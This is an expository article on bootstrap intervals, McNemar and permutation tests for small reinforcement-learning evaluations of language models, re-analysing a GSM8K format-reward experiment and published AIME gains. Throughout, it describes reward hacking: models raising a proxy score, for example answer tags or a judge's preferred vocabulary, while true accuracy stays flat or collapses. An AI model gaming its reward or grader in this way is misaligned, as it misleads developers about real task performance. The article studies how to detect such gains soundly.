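# Bootstrap intervals and permutation tests for small reinforcement-learning evaluations: when a reported gain is within noise

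## Proxy, target and the sources of chance in a reported gain

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text, to make its answers more helpful or more often correct. The score almost always stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether a program does what its user needed, so it can rise without the model getting better at the task. Researchers check for improvement on the task separately, often with a few dozen or a few hundred test questions and one or two training runs. With so few observations, a model can seem to gain or lose several points by luck. Few publications account for this. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which 16% used uncertainty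 estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### How training raises a proxy

In one step of RL fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, a scorer gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. The average score usually rises after several hundred steps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scorers, which are reward models that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers, AI judges that grade in place of people, and programmatic checkers such as unit tests. Each supplies a proxy, the score that training raises. The target is an independent measure of the task that the proxy stands for.

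*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the procedure's premise that raising the expected value of a good proxy should also raise the expected true reward. The premise can fail because a scorer measures only part of what matters. A scorer that checks only the final answer gives full marks both to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented working, so the updates reinforce both. The target is also imperfect. Wahi (2026), in the single-author preprint *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that true reward is an idealization, which researchers approximate in practice with expert review, separately written tests or other imperfect measures.

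### Four outcomes

Ulurmak and Kurban note that when the proxy rises, the target can improve, stay the same or get worse. Pairing a rise or fall in the proxy with a rise or fall in the target gives four outcomes.

| | Target rises | Target falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy rises** | Training worked as its designers intended | The statistical sign of reward hacking |
| **Proxy falls** | The task improved in ways the proxy does not register | Training failed or became unstable; no sign of hacking |

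Reward hacking means raising the proxy by exploiting its faults. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, produced a clear example with an earlier generation of models. They fine-tuned a language model against a small reward model, used a larger and more robust one as the target, and left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The starting model had a target score of 16.37. After training, the median target score over five runs was 9.16, with a standard deviation (the typical spread between runs) of 0.80. The drop is about nine times that spread, so detecting it doesn't require a sensitive test.

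Many published differences are much smaller, and measurement error can then put a study in the wrong cell. If training changed neither score, and error was equally likely to move each one up or down, independently of the other, one study in four would still show a higher proxy and a lower target.

The cell also depends on which model the final model is compared with. In an experiment in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), ordinary RL drove the proxy close to 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then dropped to 0.190 in the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and to zero in the second. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which more optimization of the proxy lowers the true reward. On a milder, hypothetical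 curve, the target climbs from 0.30 to 0.50 and slips back to 0.40, so the final model is worse than the best checkpoint saved during training but better than the starting model. Laidlaw and colleagues would not count this as hacking, because their definition requires the target to end below the starting model's level. Wahi treats any stretch of training over which the proxy rises and the target falls as a warning signal.

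### Proxy gain, target loss and the signed gap

Three quantities put numbers on the table:

- Proxy gain = the trained model's mean proxy score − the comparison model's mean proxy score.
- Target loss = the comparison model's mean target score − the trained model's mean target score. It is positive when the task got worse.
- Signed gap, g = one model's mean proxy score − the same model's mean target score. (Wang and colleagues define their "proxy gap" with the opposite sign.)

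The change in g is the trained model's g minus the starting model's. When the starting model is also the comparison model, this change equals the proxy gain plus the target loss.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a household robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but whose proxy reward counts only the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 and the target, the owner's true reward, falls from 2 to 1. The gap g, proxy minus target, moves from −2 to 0. Anyone who looked only at the final g would think the proxy was perfect. The change of 2 in g is also ambiguous, because a proxy gain of 3 with a target gain of 1 would produce the same change. Wahi therefore insists that no version of the gap replaces reporting the proxy and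 the target separately.

The gap also requires the proxy and target to be on the same scale. Multiplying the proxy by ten changes g even though every answer stays the same. A proxy that is always 5 points above the target has a g of 5, but it still ranks all answers correctly, so training on it does no harm. Taking the change in g cancels a constant offset like this but doesn't correct mismatched units. If the proxy is a reward-model score of 16 and the target is an accuracy between 0 and 1, the proxy gain and the target loss are best left in their own units.

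Some hacking does not lower the target. Wahi reports that in a production system, a revised prompt raised a judge model's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the judge's preferred vocabulary, while precision at identifying defects did not change. This was prompt optimization rather than RL, and the account is the engineer's own. Wahi counts the episode as hacking, but it falls outside the formal definition of Skalse and colleagues, which requires the true reward to fall.

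A model can also hack before RL begins. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes hacking that RL creates from hacking that was already present in the starting model and that RL fails to correct. If hacking is equally common before and after training, the proxy gain and the target loss can both be near zero, and only inspecting individual answers will reveal it.

### Where chance enters

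An item is one test question, prompt or episode, and statisticians usually start with the chance that comes from which items are drawn. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. If A can answer half of all such questions, its count over repeated draws of 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that B is better, even if both models always repeat their answers exactly. The standard deviation of an estimate over repeated draws is called its standard error, which is 5 percentage points for A's accuracy. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval, about 40% to 60% for A. The method's coverage is the share of such intervals that actually contain the true value over many repeated studies, which should be 95%.

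An interval that ignores how the questions were sampled reflects uncertainty only about the score on these 100 questions, not on other, equally suitable ones. Re-running the test does not reveal the missing uncertainty, because it uses the same questions each time. Wang makes the same objection to judging noise from a training curve. Treating related questions as independent understates the uncertainty further. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large.

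Language models normally sample each word from a probability distribution, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. An interval that ignores this randomness fails to cover the score the model would get on a second attempt at the same questions. With one answer per question, the spread of scores across questions already includes this variation. An analyst goes wrong by treating a score on a fixed exam as exact, or by counting four answers to each of 50 questions as 200 independent observations. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, the sampling of answers accounts for two-thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error) and the selection of questions for the rest. Averaging two answers per question cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

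Training has its own randomness. A random seed fixes, among other things, the order of the prompts and the answers that the model samples while it learns, and the size of the effect differs widely between set-ups:

- *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports two runs of one RL recipe on grade-school mathematics that ended at accuracies of 0.470 and 0.503. Answer sampling may explain part of the difference.
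- In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three seeds of one fine-tuning recipe spread over 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or the recipe in the same study.
- *WinDOM* (2026), on models that locate elements of a computer screen, found a spread of only 0.4 to 0.9 points between three RL runs. They started from identical weights, and the evaluation involved no sampling.

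An interval that ignores variation between training runs applies only to the checkpoint tested, not to what the same recipe would produce if someone trained again. Whether this matters depends on the claim. Showing that one model got worse at the task requires enough test items, while showing that the reward makes models worse at the task also requires several training runs.

Graders also add error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models grade 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark and traced 43.8% of the variance to the judge panel. Adding items does not reduce that part of the variance. As the test grows, the usual interval narrows around a score shifted by one judge's bias, so it becomes less likely to cover the score another reasonable judge would have given. In Messing's safety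 and ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

Measuring disagreement between judges does not detect an error they all share, such as scoring long answers too highly. If that error raises two models' scores equally, it cancels when the models are compared. It probably does not cancel if one model was trained with RL against a similar judge, because training has pushed that model towards whatever the judge overrates.

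### Tests, power and pairing

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the true difference is zero. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. If model A answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 52, and we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points and the p-value is about 0.78. This p-value is not the probability that the two models are equal. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −12 to +16 points, so B could be much better or much worse than A. The observed difference is within noise because we cannot distinguish it from chance with these data, but the true difference may still not be zero.

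Power is the probability that a study detects a true difference of a stated size. Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points with 80% power at the 5% level. His example assumes that the two models' scores correlate at 0.5 and that the sampling of answers adds no variance, so many real tests would need more questions. If a study of 100 questions finds no significant loss on the target, the true loss could still be 3 points.

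Pairing raises statistical power without new data. If both models answer the same items, the analyst can subtract their scores item by item, which removes the variation that comes from some items being hard for both. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models near 50% accuracy must differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, and by at least 8 with it. Also averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

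The bootstrap estimates a difference and its uncertainty. It redraws the observed units at random with replacement, recomputes the difference each time, and takes an interval from the spread of the results. A permutation test randomly shuffles the condition labels, such as "trained" and "untrained", many times and compares the observed difference with the differences from the shuffled data. If shuffling often produces a difference as large as the observed one, chance alone could explain it.

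For either method, the analyst has to choose the unit of analysis, which can be an answer, an item or a training run. Each unit is treated as one independent observation, so the choice determines which sources of chance the result accounts for. For example, resampling 1,000 items from a single training run gives an interval for that run's checkpoint but no information about how a second run would have turned out.

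## Fifty test questions after training on a format reward

In June 2026 a researcher posted an experiment on a public forum in which the choice between answers, items and training runs changes the conclusion. The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open language model with about half a billion parameters, and the task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The prompt asked for step-by-step working, with the final answer between a pair of answer tags. The researcher trained the model on 100 problems with GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt (here eight) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The researcher did one training run for each reward.

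In one run, the reward depended only on the tags. The proxy, the share of answers with correct tags, rose from 0.438 to 1.000 over 100 steps, while accuracy, the target, fell from 0.228 to 0.025. The researcher measured accuracy by comparing the last number in each answer with the correct solution.

A later comparison in the same post used three rewards that did depend on correct answers but differed in where the correct number had to appear. The lenient reward accepted it anywhere in the text, the last-number reward only as the last number, and the strict-tag reward only between the tags. The researcher gave the three trained models and the untrained one the same 50 test problems with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next word and so has one fixed answer per question. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted each final answer. The last column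 below comes from a separate evaluation that sampled the responses and took the last number in each as the answer.

| Reward | Correct greedy answers, out of 50 | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 23 | 0.46 | 0.265 |
| Lenient | 23 | 0.46 | 0.343 |
| Last number | 16 | 0.32 | 0.325 |
| Strict tag | 24 | 0.48 | 0.282 |

The researcher had expected the last-number reward to work best, because reading the last number had agreed most closely with the judge in a check of 500 answers. It did worst on the greedy test. The post offers this as a counterexample to the idea that the most faithful measure makes the best reward, but calls the rankings tentative. The format-only run lost 20 points of accuracy and the last-number run lost 14, but only the 20-point loss is clearly larger than chance would produce.

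### Resampling the questions

Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced the bootstrap for cases where the analyst has one sample and cannot draw more. The method treats that sample as if it were the population and draws from it. For 50 questions scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the steps are:

1. Draw 50 questions at random from the 50, with replacement, so that some questions appear several times and others not at all.
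2. Compute the accuracy on the questions drawn.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times.
4. Sort the resulting accuracies and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

This range is the percentile interval. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, suggests 1,000 repetitions for a rough interval and 10,000 when accuracy matters. For the untrained model's 23 correct answers, the interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.60.

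Efron's simplest example is this case of ones and zeros, where the bootstrap variance equals the textbook formula, accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n, so no resampling is needed. For the untrained model the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 50), or about 0.07. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions and would keep it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. The bootstrap's advantage is that the same four steps, with a small change to the first, also work when two models share the questions or each question has several answers.

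Extra repetitions make the percentiles more stable but add no information about the model. Hesterberg stresses that the resampled results centre on the observed score, not the true one. If the 50 questions happened to be easy, every resample will be easy too. He also warns that percentile intervals are too narrow in small samples, although for an average over 50 questions the bootstrap standard error is only 1% too small.

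To compare two models as if they had taken separate tests, the analyst draws 50 questions independently for each model and subtracts one accuracy from the other. The drop from 23 correct to 16 is a change of −0.14, with a standard error of √(0.46 × 0.54 / 50 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 50), or about 0.097. The 95% interval runs from about −0.33 to +0.05, so the model trained on the last-number reward could be far worse than the untrained one or slightly better.

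### Drawing both models' scores together

Both models answered the same questions, but the independent draws ignore this. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, defines a paired bootstrap for this case. The analyst resamples the questions and averages the per-question score differences between the models in each resample. If the percentile interval for this average excludes zero, the difference is significant.

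With right-or-wrong scores, a question's paired difference is −1 if only the untrained model got it right, +1 if only the trained model did, and 0 otherwise. If b questions are lost (−1) and c are gained (+1), the variance of the paired differences is (b + c)/50 − ((b − c)/50)², and the standard error of their average is √(variance/50).

The totals of 23 and 16 fix b − c at 7 but don't determine b + c. If the trained model lost seven questions and gained none, the standard error is 0.049, about half the unpaired figure. At the other extreme, if the two models never got the same question right, the trained model lost all 23 and gained 16 others, and the standard error is 0.123, larger than the unpaired figure. Pairing improves precision only if the two models tend to succeed on the same questions.

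### An exact test on the questions that changed

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the questions that changed. If training made no difference to accuracy, each changed question was equally likely to change in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin. Let n be the number of changed questions and m the smaller of the two counts. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the two-sided exact p-value, which can be written as

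p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n. With eight questions lost and one gained, n is 9 and m is 1, so p = 2 × (1 + 9) / 512 = 0.039. Kotawala points out that for right-or-wrong data this is the same as reversing the signs of the paired differences at random, which makes it a sign-flip test with an answer that can be worked out on paper.

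Every row of the next table has a net loss of seven questions out of 50. The correlation is between the two models' scores, calculated from the counts.

| Lost | Gained | Correlation | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.065 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.092 | 0.057 |
| 23 | 16 | −0.63 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The researcher compared the two sets of answers and attributed almost all the losses to small slips, such as a wrong multiplication, but the post does not report the number of losses or gains. The published totals therefore only narrow the exact p-value to between 0.016 and 0.34.

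Guessing the correlation narrows this a little. Miller's examples use a correlation of 0.5, which would put the result near the row with ten losses and three gains, where p is 0.09. Two versions of one model may be more strongly correlated. Kotawala found correlations from 0.45 to 0.99 between neighbouring models in the top ten of one leaderboard, and anything above about 0.65 would make the loss significant. The loss is also the largest of the three changes the researcher tested, and the largest of several changes is more likely to pass a threshold by luck. The strict-tag model's single extra correct answer is simpler to judge, because a net change of one question always gives an exact p-value of 1.

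The last column of the table is there because statisticians disagree about the exact test. The test guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, but p-values from small counts move in large jumps, so the real rate is usually well below that. Fagerland and colleagues calculated an average rate of 2.1% for tests with 35 to 60 pairs. They prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and averaged 3.7% at the same sizes. Its rate isn't guaranteed to stay at or below 5%, but it did in all 9,595 scenarios they tried.

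One of Fagerland and colleagues' examples has about the same number of changes as the GSM8K comparison. Among 21 children who had a stem cell transplant, seven developed over-sensitive airways and one recovered from them. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. The methods also disagree on the row with nine losses and two gains. The exact test does not reach significance, but the mid-p test does, and a paired percentile interval of roughly −0.26 to −0.02 excludes zero. A researcher who picks among these methods after seeing the results can get whichever conclusion they want. The methods can disagree on larger tests too. Kotawala describes two models that differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, where the large-sample McNemar test gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054.

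Even the best of these tests would often miss a real loss of this size. Across Fagerland and colleagues' scenarios, the mid-p test needed an average of 57 pairs to detect a 15-point difference half the time and an average of 104 pairs to detect it 80% of the time.

### Eight answers to each question

The accuracies of 0.228 before format training and 0.025 after it came from sampled answers. The post doesn't give the total number of answers, but it lists 50 evaluation problems and eight generations per prompt, which would make 400. The reported scores fit that total, since 175/400 rounds to 0.438, 91/400 rounds to 0.228, and 10/400 is 0.025. Another score appears as 0.967 in one table and 0.968 in another, which would happen if two programs rounded 387/400 (0.9675) in different directions.

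If the 400 answers were independent, the 0.2025 drop in accuracy would be nine times its standard error of 0.022. They are not independent, because a question that is hard on the first attempt is usually hard on the other seven. To account for this, a cluster bootstrap draws 50 questions with replacement, keeps all eight answers to each, and recomputes the accuracy from the resulting 400 answers. A question drawn twice counts as two separate clusters.

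Several recent papers use this method. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), each of 2,000 resamples draws 100 prompts and keeps all 100 answers to each. The cluster can also be a source table. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026), which credits the method to Field and Welsh (2007), draws whole tables together with everything that depends on them. To compare two models, the analyst keeps both models' answers to each question drawn. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) combines this pairing with clustering for questions that exist in several languages.

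Clusters matter more when the observations within each one are more alike. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares four language models on 1,200 pairs of research proposals, in 200 groups of six related pairs. Drawing whole groups made the intervals 11 to 27% wider than drawing single pairs, but didn't change the models' ranking.

### Why the collapse in accuracy survives

A cluster bootstrap of the format-only run would need the results for each question, which the post does not include, but the extreme cases can be calculated without them. The eight answers to a question carry the least information when they are always all right or all wrong, because they then amount to one answer. In that case each model gave only 50 independent answers, the standard error of the fall is 0.063, and the fall is 3.2 standard errors. Accounting for pairing would lower this to 3.1 at worst, if the two models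 never succeeded on the same question.

The truth is probably less extreme. Kotawala uses a standard correction called the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of observations in a cluster and the ICC (intra-cluster correlation) measures how alike observations in the same cluster are. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, the ICC is one third. With that ICC and eight answers per question, the design effect is 3.3, so 400 answers are equivalent to about 120 independent ones and the fall is about five standard errors.

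The normal approximation behind these figures is rough when a score is close to zero, but the exact test leads to the same conclusion. Scaled down to 50 answers, the accuracies correspond to about 11 correct before training and one after. The trained model either kept one of the 11 and lost ten (p = 0.002) or lost all 11 and gained a new one (p = 0.006). At most one question can have changed for the better, so it hardly matters that we don't know exactly how many changed in each direction. In the greedy comparison, the trained model had 16 correct answers, so as many as 16 questions could have changed for the better.

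Some bootstraps can become unreliable when a score is this close to zero. If the ten correct answers after format training all belong to two questions, about 13% of resamples will contain neither question and give an accuracy of zero. The difference between two accuracies is still easy to compute in those resamples, but odds ratios and the regression models that rely on them can break down. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports such a case, with 20 items and 84 answers to each. For a rare harmful behaviour, the large-sample test gave p = 0.025 and the cluster bootstrap gave p = 0.18, although 99.5% of the resamples agreed on the direction of the effect. A few resamples with almost no harmful answers had made the standard errors unstable.

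The same calculation casts doubt on another finding in the post. The last-number reward lowered greedy accuracy by 14 points but raised sampled accuracy from 0.265 to 0.325. The researcher suggests that training on sampled answers may improve the model's average answer without protecting its single most probable one. That could be right, since Miller warns that reducing randomness in a model's answers can change its expected score. For example, a question the model answers correctly two times in three can become one it always gets right. The untrained model scored about 0.44 with greedy decoding and 0.265 with sampling, even when the last number counted as the answer in both. But the sampled gain of 6 points is only 0.7 standard errors if each question counts as one answer, and 1.9 if all 400 answers are independent. Neither the loss nor the gain is clearly distinguishable from chance, so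 the contrast between them may need no explanation.

### One training run per reward

The model trained on the format-only reward really did collapse, at least by the last-number measure. Its accuracy had fallen to 0.060 by step 20 and stayed at or below 0.040 at the four later evaluations, so the low final score was not a one-off. But all five evaluations come from a single run, so if an unlucky seed caused the collapse early in training, it would have affected all of them.

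With one run per reward, resampling questions cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the seed. The 14-point loss under greedy decoding has this problem as well as a wide interval. Runs of one recipe with different seeds can end several points apart, as in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, and the forum experiment does not show how far apart three runs with the last-number reward would end. One counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, as the researcher argues, but it has to be a loss that the reward caused, and the experiment does not establish this.

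There is also reason to expect the collapse in the format-only run to recur, since the model earned no reward for a correct answer. The researcher adds that once every answer has the tags, all eight answers in a group score the same and GRPO has nothing left to reinforce. This may explain why accuracy never recovered, but not why it fell in the first place, because most of the fall happened in the first 20 steps, while the share of answers with tags was still rising. How often format-only training lowers accuracy, and by how much, will remain unknown until someone repeats the run with other seeds.

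The untrained model's scores provide a small check on the noise that doesn't come from training. Its sampled accuracy before the various runs was 0.228, 0.258 and 0.265, although its weights were the same each time. The researcher attributes the lowest score to a different type of graphics card, but sampling new answers each time would be enough to explain it, because sampling 400 answers can give each score a standard error of up to 2 percentage points.

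The bootstrap also doesn't account for errors in scoring the answers. The researcher checked the last-number measure against the judge on 500 answers, of which 28% were correct. That rate is close to the untrained model's accuracy but far above that of the model trained on format alone. The post doesn't report the judge's scores for the format-trained model. If training changed how that model writes its answers, part of the fall from 0.228 to 0.025 could come from scoring errors, and every resample would repeat them.

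## Re-testing published gains on thirty-question mathematics exams

Many claims that RL improves mathematical reasoning are based on fewer questions than the 50 in the GSM8K experiment. Researchers often use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students that has 30 questions each year, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model answers 40% of the questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30), or about 9 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 58%.

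Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested about thirty published models to see which of the reported gains held up. The original papers used different software and sampling settings, and averaged between one and 64 answers per question. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model with the same software on the same type of graphics card, after tuning the sampling settings for each model. They ran AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 (another competition, with 40 questions) ten times per model, and three larger tests three times per model. Repeated runs of a model used the same weights and differed only in the sampling seed, which fixes the random choices the model makes while writing its answers.

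A preliminary study with 20 runs of each of nine models reported a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 points. On 30 questions, sampling alone can produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 points, so it can't explain the upper figure, which may be the range between runs instead. In the main results, the standard deviations on AIME reach 8.9 points and are mostly between 3 and 7. Scores also varied with hardware, by up to 8 points for one model on AIME 2024 across five computing clusters.

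### Which gains survived

The table shows five of the nine RL-trained models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B ("R1-Distill" below). Each score is an average over ten runs, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation across runs. The gains in standard errors are calculated from those figures and account only for variation from sampling answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain | AIME 2025 | Gain |
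|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (start) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | | 22.3 ± 5.2 | |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 2.6 (0.9 SE) | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 0.4 (0.2 SE) |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 3.3 (1.4 SE) | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 1.7 (0.8 SE) |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 6.0 (2.6 SE) | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 1.7 (0.7 SE) |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 7.6 (3.7 SE) | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 4.7 (2.3 SE) |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 8.3 (3.2 SE) | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 8.0 (3.7 SE) |

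When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested the Open-RS models, they found almost nothing left of the 10 to 15 point gains reported on several tests. They also found no significant improvement for STILL-3, or for Light-R1, which started from a larger model. They judged that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly.

Their headline chart compares the gains with the spread of R1-Distill's individual runs. This is a stricter standard than it looks, because an average of ten runs varies less than a single run. For R1-Distill, the average has a standard error of 4.8 / √10, or 1.5 points. By that measure, STILL-3 and FastCuRL did score higher than R1-Distill on the 2024 questions. This doesn't show that they would do so on other questions, and STILL-3's result on the 2025 exam suggests that it might not.

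Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret smaller gains on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024 as overfitting to the 2024 exam. The evidence for this is weak for FastCuRL, whose two gains differ by 2.9 points, only about one standard error. It is stronger for LIMR, an RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained 10 points on the 2024 exam (from 20.7 to 30.7) and lost 0.9 on the 2025 exam (from 8.7 to 7.8). Even so, the starting model scored much lower on the 2025 exam, so RL may have had fewer nearly solved problems to work on.

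RL did better on models that had received little training beyond learning to predict text. On MATH500, a 500-question test, three RL methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version rose from 51.7% to 73.5%. These gains are far larger than the noise in a 500-question test. However, Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the 7B model scored higher, at 82.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues say that one RL-trained model, Open Reasoner Zero, beat its instruction-tuned counterpart on every test, but their results show it 3.3 points behind on Minerva.

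They contrast RL with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. OpenThinker, a 7B model trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, against 12.3% and 7.3% for its starting model. Gains of 18 and 19 points are unlikely to be due to chance. But this is not a controlled comparison of the two training methods, because the supervised models learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and most of the RL experiments began from other starting points. R1-Distill had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so RL had to improve on those gains. Supervised training can also overfit. OpenThinker2 scored 22 points higher than OpenThinker on AIME 2024 but 7 points lower on MATH500.

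### More questions or more answers

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs per model on small tests. They call this averaging "bootstrapping", although it doesn't involve resampling the questions. To show what extra answers can achieve, Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

(B + W/K) / n

where n is the number of questions and K the number of answers to each. B is the between-question variance, which measures how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to the next. W is the within-question variance, which measures how much answers to the same question vary. More answers reduce only the W term, while more questions reduce both.

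The re-evaluation has enough data to estimate both parts of the standard error for R1-Distill. With one answer per question and an accuracy of 28.7%, the total standard error is √(0.287 × 0.713 / 30), or 8.3 points. The within-question part is the spread between runs on the same questions, 4.8 points. Variances add, so the between-question part is √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points.

The within-question part is therefore about a third of the variance here, compared with two-thirds in Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty. This would make sense if R1-Distill nearly always solves some AIME questions and nearly always fails others. The estimate is rough because it relies on a standard deviation from only ten runs, but a later measurement is consistent with it. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averaged 32 answers per question on AIME 2024 and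 found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points between repeats. Multiplying by √32 gives 4 to 7 points for a single answer per question.

The next table shows what extra answers buy on a 30-question exam.

| Answers per question | Standard error of R1-Distill's score | Standard error of DeepScaleR's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 64 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Unlimited | 6.7 | 4.1 |

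Sampling eight answers per question slightly reduces the standard error of a single model's score, and sampling 64 hardly reduces it further. Four years of AIME, with 120 questions and one answer to each, would give a standard error of about 4.1 points. That is lower than with 30 questions and 64 answers to each, and it requires 120 answers instead of 1,920.

Extra answers per question help more when comparing two models on the same questions, because pairing reduces the between-question variation in the difference. The last column assumes that the between-question standard error of the difference is half the within-question one. Under that assumption, using eight answers instead of one cuts the total standard error from 9.1 to 5.0 points. Wang found that the ratio was typically less than half on MATH500. An exact figure for these two models would require their individual AIME answers, which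 Hochlehnert and colleagues have released.

We next test whether the surviving gains would carry over to new questions. With ten answers per question and both years combined, DeepScaleR's average gain of 8.2 points is about 2.6 standard errors. FastCuRL's gain of 6.2 points is 2.3 standard errors, and STILL-3's gain of 3.9 points is 1.2. DeepScaleR still comes out best, but its lead over FastCuRL is smaller than the original verdict suggests. Because nine RL-trained models were compared with R1-Distill, a result of 2.3 standard errors for one of them is weaker evidence than it would be from a single comparison.

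### Weak baselines and current practice

A reported gain can also be wrong because the starting model's score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on RL for language models, including some that reported improvements from random rewards or from a single training example. In most of them, the starting model scored well below what its developer or a standardized evaluation had reported. In several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when evaluated correctly. More questions or sampling seeds would not have exposed this error, because it repeats in every run. Prabhu also co-wrote the re-evaluation, so the two critiques are not fully independent.

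If training mostly teaches a model to format its answers as the grader expects, its score rises even though it hasn't become better at mathematics. The forum version of the analysis, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, argues that better prompts, answer parsing and sampling settings could produce the same improvements without any training. Training may still have a real effect in some cases. *Mirage or Method?*, a later conference paper, proposes that the surprising results may hold only under some conditions and tries to identify those conditions.

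Reporting practice in 2026 is mixed. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) averages over five seeds but leaves standard deviations and paired significance tests for a later version. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* treats differences of a point or less on 30 questions as noise, but its measurements suggest a higher threshold. If each of two scores has a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points, their difference must reach about 2 to 3 points to be significant, even when both scores come from the same questions.

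Scores averaged over many answers still vary noticeably between evaluations. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports six evaluations of one RL-trained model on AIME 2025, with scores ranging from 20.4% to 23.3%. It also pools 120 questions from four years of AIME, which reduces both parts of the variance. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) split 128 answers per AIME 2024 question into 16 evaluations of eight answers each and found that scores had a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 6 points across evaluations, depending on the metric.

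### Intervals that miss too often

The calculations so far use the normal approximation, which is the source of the 1.96 in the usual 95% interval. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this for large samples, because averages of many independent scores approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the approximation is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred questions.

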